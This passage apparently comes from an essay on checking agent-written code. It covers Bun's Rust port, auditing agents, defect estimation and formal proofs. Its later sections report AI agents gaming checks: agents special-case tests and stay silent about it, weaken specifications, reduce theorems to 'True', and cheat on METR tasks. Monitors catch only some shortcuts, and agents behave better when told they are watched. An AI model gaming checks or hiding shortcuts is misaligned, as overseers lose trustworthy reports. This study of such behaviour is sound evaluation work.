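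Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner said that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but tests could still have been changed.

#### After the merge

Claude Code has used the Rust version since a release on 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found the new Bun's version number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that it switched. The stable release did not come out until 20 August. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists promised dates that Sumner missed, from 7 July onwards.

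The release notes, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), claim that Bun fixes over 2,900 issues and passes 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older program it aims to replace. Node.js's developers wrote these tests for their own product, which makes the tests a useful outside check on Bun. By 10 October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) had announced another 166 fixes. These totals don't separate faults that the port introduced from older ones, so they can't show how many regressions the original count of 19 left out.

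Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* names three conditions for repeating the port: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on models without knowing how well it will work. The team in the invented example may not have a test suite that strong. Its task is also different. A port is supposed to preserve behaviour, so nearly every difference is suspicious, but an agent that adds features changes behaviour on purpose.

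Paul Dix, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks agents can keep refining complex software wherever someone can build a system to verify it. He thinks some people underrate the Bun port because its agents had an oracle to compare against. The invented team can use its last trusted version as an oracle for the old features, but people have to write the scenarios and properties for the new ones.

### What these tests miss

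A test can't detect a fault in behaviour that nobody recorded or described. Bun's team ran its test suite on every commit of the Zig version and fed that version random programs day and night to find crashes. Even so, the Rust release fixed at least 128 faults that remained in the last Zig version. A differential test also passes when both versions give the same wrong answer.

Security faults are especially easy to miss because recorded requests come mostly from honest customers, while attackers look for requests that nobody expected. After the merge, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and tested every parser (the parts of Bun that read code and data files) with generated inputs. The tests with generated inputs had led to about 15 pull requests after 100 billion runs. Such testing is good at finding crashes, but it can't find a missing permission check unless somebody specifies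 who should have access to what.

Some faults depend on timing. Suppose a customer in the invented example asks twice for a €50 refund, and the second request arrives while the program is still handling the first. The program might check both requests before it records either refund, and so pay twice. Replaying requests one at a time never triggers this fault. If the team sends them in pairs and the fault occurs on average once in 50,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts have only about an 18% chance of revealing it. The team can improve its chances by adding a short delay between the check and the payment in a test copy of the program, but only if it already suspects a fault there.

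Tests of behaviour also can't show whether people will be able to maintain the code. Sumner dealt with this by keeping the structure his team already knew. Even so, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests in August and, over one month, 15,800 commits from the project's bot compared with 790 from Sumner. Stanford Law School's main worry about software factories is that when the software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it.

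## Having other agents audit the changes

Some engineers argue that only agents can read code as fast as agents write it. One person would need about 95 hours to read the changes in the invented example. An agent can read each change in minutes, and a team can run dozens of agents at once. Cloudflare has agents review its engineers' merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests). Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) gives a median time of 3 minutes and 39 seconds per review, and an average cost of $1.68 for changes that get the full set of reviewers. At that price, auditing all 140 agent commits would cost about $235.

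Some companies already have too many changes for careful human review. Datadog (2026), which sells monitoring software, reports nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and warns that tired reviewers may let malicious changes through. Osmani points out that agents don't get tired by the thirtieth pull request of the day. He cites Anthropic's claim that its review agent increased substantive reviews from 16% to 54% of the company's pull requests.

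If an audit finds a real fault, the team can fix it. It's harder to know what to conclude when an audit finds nothing.

### Starting a fresh session

The simplest design is to give the diff to a new session that has no memory of writing the code. According to *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026), Anthropic recommends this because the first agent's reasoning can't influence the new session. In an adversarial review, the team also tells the new session to assume the change is wrong, as Sumner did when porting Bun.

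The team should also hide the first agent's explanations from the auditing agents by withholding its commit messages, and could remove its comments from the copy under audit. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people had found during review or later. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a comment and the pull request's description both misdescribed what the code did, and every model accepted the faulty code. In another case, Claude Opus 5 used the faulty line as its standard for judging the rest of the file.

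But the diff alone leaves out too much, so an auditor needs a read-only copy of the whole repository. In the same tests, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff. Agents also did worse on large diffs, so the invented team shouldn't give all 38,000 lines to one session. It could instead divide the work by module and compare the current version of each module with the last trusted one, so that faults caused by two commits together can be found in one session.

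The agents spent about 75% of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. The team can require a failing test for each reported fault, so that a person can run the test instead of relying on an agent's opinion.

### Using several specialised reviewers

Cloudflare starts up to seven reviewers for each change. They cover areas such as security, performance, code quality and documentation, and one checks whether the standing instructions for coding agents are still accurate. Each reviewer has a list of things to ignore, such as, for the security reviewer, risks that would need unlikely conditions. A coordinator then merges duplicate findings, checks doubtful ones against the source code, and drops the weak ones.

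A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets one reviewer and the coordinator, while any change to security-sensitive files gets the full set of reviewers. Before the review, a filter removes lock files, which list the exact version of every outside package. That reduces noise in everyday work, but the agent in the invented example added three dependencies, so its team should keep lock files in the review.

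More agents don't always find many more bugs. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of adding agents to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, these designs found 2.8% more of the known bugs at 3.7 times the cost. Asking one agent for a more complete list found 5.3% more at a similar cost, though the same request made almost no difference for Claude Opus 5. None of the designs had fixed specialists like Cloudflare's, so the study doesn't directly test that approach.

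Using different products may help more. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four of them on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one product and none by all four. Osmani takes this as evidence that the products complement each other. It could also mean that many of the flags were false alarms, which different products are unlikely to raise in the same place.

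### Auditing against a frozen specification

An auditor that sees only the code has to guess what the code should do. A frozen specification is a description of the required behaviour that the team writes before anyone writes the code and doesn't change afterwards. Agents can compare the code with the specification repeatedly until they find no more differences.

Abenhaïm, a developer in Paris, reported a trial of this method in July 2026. In his 717,725-line extension for the VS Code editor, closing a panel stopped the AI request running there. He wanted the request to continue, and the panel to show the same live output without gaps or repeats when the user reopened it. Much of the code assumed that the panel stayed open, and no existing test covered the new behaviour.

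He used AICode, his company's own agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. The work had four stages:

1. The agent wrote a specification from a plain request and a short discussion. Abenhaïm skimmed it.
2. In 14 separate sessions, the agent compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections. The number of files to change grew from 110 to 160. The 14th session found nothing, so Abenhaïm froze the specification, which was 55 pages long.
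3. The agent wrote the code in about two hours and 22 minutes. A further session, lasting under an hour, fixed compiler errors and failing tests.
4. In 17 more sessions, the agent compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections.

Nobody reviewed the code, and nobody started the application until the 17th audit was over. The application then behaved as specified, the older unit tests showed no regressions, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about 30 later sessions. The change touched 189 files, and the whole operation took three days and cost $2,430 in model fees.

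The 17 code audits led to these numbers of corrections:

10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0, 0

Abenhaïm stopped after two audits in a row found nothing, though he hadn't fixed that rule in advance. The number of corrections didn't fall steadily. The fifth audit led to only two, but the next three led to 28 in total. The 15th led to ten, although five earlier audits with three or four each might have suggested that the work was nearly done. Some corrections may have introduced new faults, or some sessions may have looked at code that earlier ones had neglected, but the totals don't show which.

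This is one case with no comparison. Abenhaïm built the application and the agent, and his company distributes the agent, so he has an interest in the result. The code is closed, so nobody else can inspect it or repeat the work. He did publish more than 1,500 pages of session logs, and anyone can download the application and try the new feature. But 30 sessions without a bug are limited evidence that timing-dependent code works, because a fault that appears in one session in 50 has a 55% chance of not showing up in 30.

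The team in the invented example would also have trouble copying the method, because its agent has already written the code. A specification derived from the current version would have the same flaw as tests recorded from it, so the team should base the specification on the tasks it originally assigned and on what the last trusted version did. It should also have the auditors report faults without fixing them, because another 116 corrections by agents would also be unreviewed.

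Defect counts were also uneven in Calboreanu's (2026) *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, in which agents audited 7,152 lines of written instructions for a system of seven agents. Nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. The one defect found in the eighth round was the most serious. One agent produced a field called `priority_score`, but the next agent expected `fix_priority`. In the early rounds, the auditing agents mostly looked at one file at a time, so they couldn't have found this mismatch. Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends waiting for two.

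### What an empty audit shows

Suppose an audit has a 30% chance of finding a particular defect. Two independent audits both miss it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. In general, if each audit finds the defect with probability p, k independent audits all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.3, it takes nine audits to bring the chance that they all miss it below 5%.

Two empty audits say more about whether there are many defects left. If five remain and the audits find each one independently, the chance that both audits miss all five is 0.49⁵, or about 3%:

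| Chance that one audit finds a given defect | Two audits both miss one defect | Two audits both miss all five defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 9% | under 0.01% |

So stopping after two empty audits is a reasonable way to rule out a large number of defects that the agent is fairly good at finding. Two empty audits are weak evidence against a single disastrous defect, and no evidence against one that the agent can't detect. A team could estimate p with seeded defects, which are faults planted on purpose to test whether a check finds them. Calboreanu planted five in a 114-line set of instructions and had models from four companies audit it three times each. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five every time. Grok 4.3 missed the same one in all three runs, so running it again would probably not have helped.

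Real audits don't fit this simple model well. If Abenhaïm's 15th audit found ten defects with a 0.3 chance of finding each, about 23 probably remained. The chance that the next two audits would then find nothing is about one in 13 million. More likely, findings come in groups, for example because a session that notices one mistake also finds every copy of it. The chance of finding any particular defect may then be much higher or lower than 0.3.

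*The History Is the Detector* (2026) found such grouping in a security scanner that uses past security fixes to pick out suspicious code and has a model judge each place. When the model's judgements changed between runs, they tended to change for several places in the same batch. Ten identical scans of Pillow, an image library, each reported between 125 and 147 places, but 243 different places in total. Of these, 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. The extra runs did add findings here, even though Osmani calls four copies of one model "a single reviewer with a larger invoice". The scans didn't confirm that these findings were real faults.

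Adding other models can help more. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested 24 combinations of model and software on one production codebase and confirmed 265 different causes of security faults. The most productive combination found only 60.4% of these causes in two runs, and 14.3% were found by just one model.

### Estimating how many defects remain

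Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many defects remain in code. Biologists mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish appear in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying the method to software inspections, and uses it for work people do with AI.

Suppose two audits of the same version find 12 and 10 defects, with 6 in common. The second audit found half of the first audit's 12. If it also found about half of all the defects, there are about 20 in total:

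N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of defects found by each audit, m is the number found by both, and N is the estimated total. Together, the audits found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects out of an estimated 20, so about four remain.

The method works only if nobody fixes defects between the two audits, because both audits must have a chance to find each defect. This is why it doesn't work on Abenhaïm's figures. Two audits may also be too few. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate.

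Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the code has ten more defects that neither audit can find, perhaps because both agents trust the same misleading comment. The audits still find 12 and 10 defects with 6 in common, so the estimate is still 20. But the real total is 30, so 14 defects remain unfound, not the estimated four.

The estimate can be too low even if each audit could have found any of the defects. Suppose there are ten obvious defects, which each audit finds 90% of the time, and 30 obscure ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each audit finds 12 defects, and about 8.4 of them are the same. The formula gives a total of about 17, when there are 40. Because both audits mostly find the obvious defects, the large overlap makes the search look nearly complete. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of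 the method that allow for some defects being harder to find than others, but these versions can't count defects that no auditor could find.

The Pillow scans show how large that gap can be. A version of capture–recapture estimated that the scanner could report about 302 places, so ten runs had apparently found 80% of them. But the old version of Pillow under test contained 21 security flaws that its developers had since disclosed and fixed. Sixteen of these never reached the model, mostly because the scanner's rules didn't pick out the code, so more runs would not have found them. Different tools can also miss the same flaws. In a test on wolfSSL, a security library, five setups together missed 21 of 64 known flaws.

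False alarms have the opposite effect, because two audits are less likely to share a false finding than a real one. Suppose three of the first audit's 12 findings and two of the second's 10 are wrong, and all six shared ones are real. Removing the wrong findings lowers the estimate from 20 to 9 × 8 / 6 = 12, so the team has to confirm the findings before using the formula. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, when a model found a flaw on Snyk's own list, it found it in all five runs 85% of the time. About half of the models' other findings appeared in only one run, though some of those may be real flaws that Snyk's scanner had missed.

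### How many bugs automated reviewers find

The best review agent that Yang and colleagues tested was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Its five most serious findings included the known bug in 71.9% of tasks, at an average cost of $2.97. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had noticed only later. Five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% overall.

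Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from two private repositories at a large company, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project to find. Across the tests, the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

Older models and other tests give lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Nutanix, tested automated reviewers on 174 changes to Python projects. The best systems, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that judges an automated reviewer by whether developers like its comments could therefore be misled about how many defects it finds. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports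 that tools including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Devin Review identified only about 40% of the issues human reviewers had raised.

Companies that run these systems at scale publish fewer measurements of this kind. In 30 days, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests and reported 159,103 findings. Engineers overrode it on 0.6% of the merge requests. This override rate doesn't measure false alarms, because the system blocks a merge only for serious findings and engineers can dismiss the rest. Cloudflare doesn't report what share of real bugs the system catches, but it says its reviewers struggle with architecture, effects on other systems, and subtle timing bugs.

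Datadog tested OpenAI's Codex on pull requests that had contributed to past incidents. According to OpenAI, engineers judged that Codex's feedback would have made a difference in more than ten cases, about 22% of the incidents examined. People had already reviewed these changes, so the feedback would have added something their reviews missed. But OpenAI sells Codex, the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, and the figure doesn't include warnings about harmless changes. According to the industry group AAIF, Datadog also has a reviewer that looks only for reliability risks, such as a missing timeout, and has to verify each concern before reporting it.

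Estimates of false alarms vary even more. Osmani cites a benchmark in which about 49% of CodeRabbit's findings were correct. Osmani also cites Anthropic's report that its engineers marked under 1% of its review agent's findings as wrong. The two figures measure different things, since an engineer may ignore a bad comment without marking it.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked three of Anthropic's models to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 made needless edits in 64% of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in all of its runs. Claude Fable 5.1 made needless edits in 80% of its runs and deleted the feature in the other 20%. When the agents also had results from a separate checker, which reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five pull requests are a small sample, and asking for fixes invites edits, but the results are another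 reason to let an auditing agent report problems but not change the code.

Suppose again that 7 of the 140 agent commits in the invented example are harmful. An auditor with a 71.9% chance of finding each one will find about five on average, and has only about a 10% chance of finding all seven. If it also wrongly flags a tenth of the 133 harmless commits, people will have about 18 commits to check. At the average size, that is roughly 4,900 lines, or 12 hours of reading instead of 95. However, about two harmful commits will remain among the 122 that the auditor didn't flag.

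## Proving that the code meets a specification

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody runs, and auditing agents miss faults even in files they have read. A formal proof covers every input that its statement allows. It requires a mathematical specification, which is less ambiguous than a frozen specification in ordinary English. A small program checks the proof step by step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the code or the proof, so a team can accept a valid proof from an agent it doesn't trust. But the team still has to decide whether the specification describes what it wants.

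### Preconditions, postconditions and proof checkers

A precondition is what must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is what must be true afterwards. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, write the claim to prove roughly like this:

for all s and t: φ(s) and (P, started in s, finishes in t) ⟹ ψ(s, t)

Here P is the program, s and t are its starting and final states, φ is the precondition and ψ is the postcondition. A program that never finishes satisfies this formula, so the team needs a separate proof that P stops.

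One of their examples is a loop that adds up the whole numbers from N down to 1. It keeps a running total and a counter, adds the counter to the total, and lowers the counter by one until it reaches zero. The precondition is N ≥ 0. The proof uses a more general claim: if the total is S and the counter is M, the loop will finish with S + M(M + 1)/2. This is clearly true when M is zero. Otherwise, one pass through the loop changes the total to S + M and the counter to M − 1. If the claim holds for the smaller counter, the final total is

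(S + M) + (M − 1)M/2 = S + M(M + 1)/2

so it holds for M too. Testing the loop up to N = 1,000 would leave 1,001 unchecked, but this argument covers every N.

Programmers write such proofs in a proof assistant, like Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. An agent can find a proof by guesswork, because a part of the proof assistant called the kernel checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow from the rules.

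### Why proofs may now be affordable

Until recently, few teams had the time to prove that their code met a specification. The best-known program with such a proof is seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. According to *Prediction* (Martin Kleppmann, 2025), the proof is 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years, or half a person-day for each line of C. At that rate, the 38,000 lines in the invented example would take about 87 person-years. Keeping a proof up to date also took a lot of work. One new seL4 feature took about a person-year to re-verify, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026).

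Kleppmann, a computer scientist, argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects any step a model invents, and the model tries again. He would rather have an agent prove its code correct than have people review it. He expects the hard part to become writing the specification, though he considers that much easier than writing the proof. When he wrote this in December 2025, an expert still had to guide the process. By July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reported that general agents such as Claude Code and Codex outperformed purpose-built proof systems.

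In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) makes a similar argument but puts more weight on independence. An agent can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, but a proof has to cover all inputs. He wants proofs to be checked by a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely, and he wants other programmers to write their own versions of it as a cross-check. He also thinks the company that supplies the AI shouldn't supply the verifier. De Moura is Lean's chief architect, so he has a stake in the argument.

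His main evidence is an experiment by his colleague Kim Morrison, in which Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean with little guidance. Claude proved that compressing any data under one gibibyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem alone doesn't show that the program compresses anything, since two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The Lean version had passed zlib's existing tests before Claude began the proofs.

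### When the specification is too weak

Suppose a team specifies a sorting function only by saying that its output must be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A prover will accept it. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input isn't enough either:

| Output for the input [3, 1, 3] | In order | Same length | Rearrangement of the input |
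|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Yes | No | No |
| [1, 3] | Yes | No | No |
| [0, 0, 0] | Yes | Yes | No |
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The team fixes the specification by requiring the output to be in order and to contain each value as many times as the input does. For a list of numbers, only one output meets both conditions.

Language models write specifications with similar gaps. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a function that was meant to find the largest number in a list but returned 0 for [5, 3, 7]. Its postcondition accepted any non-negative result. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to specify that two numbers share no factor other than 1, but it only ruled out pairs in which both were even, so 3 and 6 passed. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a verifier will even accept the postcondition "true", which every program satisfies.

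*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a way to find such gaps. It calls a specification weak if two programs both satisfy it but give different outputs for the same valid input. To find such a pair, its method makes small changes to the program, keeps the altered versions that the verifier still accepts, and runs them on generated inputs. Under the first sorting specification, a correct function and the one that returns an empty list would be such a pair. Someone still has to judge whether the difference matters. If two customers have the same name, for example, a list sorted by name could reasonably show either one first.

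### Proving that two versions behave the same

A team can sometimes avoid writing a new specification by using its last trusted version as one. Equivalence checking tries to prove that a changed function gives the same result as the old one for every input in scope:

for all x: φ(x) ⟹ old(x) = new(x)

Proving that code meets a specification is most useful for refactoring, which means rewriting code without intending to change what it does. Agents don't do this reliably. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) analysed 3,538 refactorings by six models and found that all six had trouble preserving behaviour, even though they were told to avoid unsafe rewriting.

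In the simplest cases, the proof is very short. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes a tool that generates a theorem that the old and new functions agree on every input. In its published examples, the proof consists of replacing both function names with their definitions and confirming that the results are identical. Proofs for deeper changes take more work. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an attempt to prove optimised assembly code equivalent to functions in Lean that succeeded only for tiny functions.

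In the invented example, the differential test found the tax rounding error only because the recorded requests included affected orders. An equivalence proof for all orders would fail even if no affected order had been recorded. But if the precondition limits the claim to orders with a single item, the two calculations are identical and the proof succeeds even though the error remains. The team therefore has to read the precondition as carefully as the postcondition.

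Agents do narrow preconditions in this way. Zhai and colleagues asked a model to write and prove specifications for small programs in a language where some familiar symbols had swapped meanings. In 31 of 124 attempts without special guidance, the specification excluded inputs it should have covered. Some specifications allowed only inputs for which the program's loop never ran.

### An audit of proofs with planted defects

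Zhai and colleagues also tested whether an AI auditor could recognise proofs that don't establish what they should. They prepared two packages for each of 12 small Python tasks, one sound and one with a seeded defect. Each package contained a program, a specification and a proof. All 24 passed the prover, including the 12 with defects.

The auditor was GPT-5.6 Sol. It examined each package in a fresh session, without seeing the other version or any earlier review.

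| Planted defect | Caught at first | Caught after retries |
|---|---|---|
| The postcondition accepts wrong results | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| An unproved rule lets the proof skip part of the program | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The proof is about different code | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The model of Python behaves differently from Python | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The auditor caught 10 of the 12 defects on the first attempt. The other two attempts produced no report because the model's provider lacked capacity, and the auditor caught both defects on a retry. It accepted all 12 sound packages.

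This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even for 12 out of 12, the 95% confidence interval starts at 75.8%, so the auditor might miss almost a quarter of such defects. The defects were artificial, and the researchers chose tasks that were easy to inspect. The only human reviewer was one of the authors, who knew which packages were supposed to be defective and spent about five minutes on each pair.

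A similar problem arose by accident in a much larger project. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, used agents to move CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, from Rocq to Lean. The translated code built successfully, but the first audit found that agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True". Lean would have accepted a trivial proof of each one. The audit came before most of the proof work, so the agents could repair the statements first.

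### Cost and scale in 2026

CompCert4Lean took one expert about six weeks. The agents completed all 4,908 recorded proofs, and only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. The recorded work used 83.5 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), about 59% of them for reviewing and repairing the translation. The agents had existing proofs to follow, so their task was easier than verifying new code. Wang and colleagues have not proved that the Lean definitions match the originals, and rely on audits and extensive tests instead.

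In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of MIT used Claude Code to verify, in 102 days, a small teaching operating system kernel called xv6 that had no proof when they started. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof development has about 1.6 million lines, some of them generated by tools. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. In one, a program could create so many links to a file that the link counter overflowed, and deleting a link then crashed the system. Each time the researchers changed the kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

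That comes to about 65 lines of kernel code a day, including the time to build the method. At the same pace, the 3,800 high-risk lines in the invented example would take about two months. Ordinary business code should be easier to verify than a kernel, but few teams have as much expertise as the researchers, who designed the overall method themselves and wrote about three times as much text in prompts as in their paper.

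The researchers also had to watch what the agents were proving. Early on, when specifications and proofs shared a file, agents sometimes weakened a specification to make its proof easier. One agent couldn't prove a function correct because the function contained a bug, so the agent changed the kernel and added an unproved assumption. Near the end, the researchers learned that their theorem about surviving crashes was empty, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

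Rocq checks the 1.6 million lines, so people don't have to read them. But people do have to trust the definitions behind the main theorem, which come to 4,627 lines plus a 21,212-line model of the processor. Much of this describes hardware and could be reused for other software, but it is a lot to read for a kernel of 6,657 lines. The theorem also doesn't show that the system will ever respond, or that one program can't leak data to another.

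Small proofs can take little time and money. ImperialViolet reports that several models proved the main properties of a table in a decompression program in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models first had to change the code to make it easier to reason about, and the finished program ran ten times slower than the standard one.

### Faults outside the proof

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes reports searching the Lean version of zlib for faults by running it on unusual inputs. More than 105 million runs produced no memory fault in the verified code, but they exposed two faults elsewhere. The program's archive reader, which had no proofs, could crash after reading a false file size. The other fault was in the runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run.

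A proof can also rely on more than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The security company used a text function that gave one result in Lean's logic and another when compiled. The kernel was sound, but the proof used an option called `native_decide`, which requires the user to trust the compiler as well. Lean's developers have fixed the fault. A team can detect this kind of dependence by having Lean list the assumptions behind a theorem. It can also run the proof through a second kernel, and a talk by Lean (2026) lists four, written in three languages.

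### Which code to prove

Proof works best for code with short, stable rules where a single exception could do serious harm. De Moura's examples include cryptography, storage, network protocols and parsers, and he notes that Amazon's cloud business has used Lean to verify Cedar, its authorization system. Zhai and colleagues proved rules for programs that move digital money, including rules for transfers from an account to itself. Their first runs on such programs cost about $172 in AI usage, not counting later corrections or people's time.

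In the invented example, the refund code is a good candidate, and the team could try to prove the refund rules that it tested on generated orders. A proof must cover every branch, so the attempt would fail at the gift-card branch, where nothing establishes ownership, even if nobody had thought of gift cards beforehand. But a proof would miss the double refund if it modeled the program as handling only one request at a time.

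Most of the other code is a poor candidate for proof. Nobody can write a useful theorem saying that a help page is clear or that search results are in a sensible order, and a feature that calls a language model has no single correct output. Where the program depends on a payment provider, the team has to assume how the provider behaves. Proof also doesn't repair stored data. The team could prove that the current version never deletes another delivery note, but it would still have to recover the notes already lost from the midnight backup.

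## Whether the checks are independent of the agent

A team can undo the agent's changes without judging them, but every other method relies on a check, such as a test suite, a reviewer, an auditing agent or a specification. If the agent wrote or influenced that check, a pass may only reflect the agent's mistake. An agent can affect a check by altering the tests, by making an error the checker would also make, or by altering the tools that build and run the program. People disagree about how much evidence a pass provides in these cases.

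### Tests that no correct program can pass

Shortcuts are hard to count because a program that games a test passes it, just as a working program does. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests contradict the written task. In one version of each task, they changed a single expected result, so a test of a prime-checking function might require it to report that 7 isn't prime. In another, they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the written task and to stop if the tests were wrong. An agent that followed these instructions would fail the tests every time, so every pass must have come from a shortcut.

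On tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected test result had been changed and 54% when the tests conflicted. On short programming puzzles with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the tested input and returned the expected result.

Zhong and colleagues also tried to prevent agents from taking shortcuts to pass the tests. Hiding the tests almost eliminated shortcuts, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from passing by editing them, but agents could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases. When GPT-5 could end a task by asking for a person, the rate at which it took shortcuts on the conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%. The same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

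*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the puzzle experiment with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. All of these passes came from special cases in the program, and no agent left an edited test behind. A team that only compared the test files with their old versions would have found nothing wrong.

Adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions made a large difference on 60 of these tasks:

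| Sentence added | Tasks passed by a shortcut |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

Sonnet still solved as many ordinary tasks as before. When Ghosh asked the agents for a final report, they named the special case in all 55 shortcuts in the study. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 shortcuts. A team that can reopen the agent's old sessions should therefore ask about special cases, which takes little effort and may reveal some. It shouldn't treat a denial as evidence that the code is sound, because some models have concealed misbehaviour.

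An AI judge also caught all 55 shortcuts, but the tasks were small puzzles. On the larger projects in the 2025 experiment, AI monitors caught only 42% to 65% of shortcuts.

None of these figures measures how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. But an agent that works for nine nights will probably run into a wrong test or a task it can't do, with nobody awake to help.

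### Tasks that an honest agent could finish

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 tasks that were possible, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately. Zhao and colleagues held back other tests that used the same features together. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group results in another, while a hidden test did both at once. They then calculated the gap:

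gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Large gaps were also more common in large programs. The gap that only a tenth of runs exceeded grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

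In one run, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of such gaming. That seems too strong, because an agent that honestly tried to make the features work together and failed would also produce a gap. Either way, the visible tests make the program look better than it is.

Shortcuts can also change conclusions about what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when METR counted cheating attempts as failures,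 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

METR considers none of these figures robust. It also needed OpenAI's approval to publish them, though it says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

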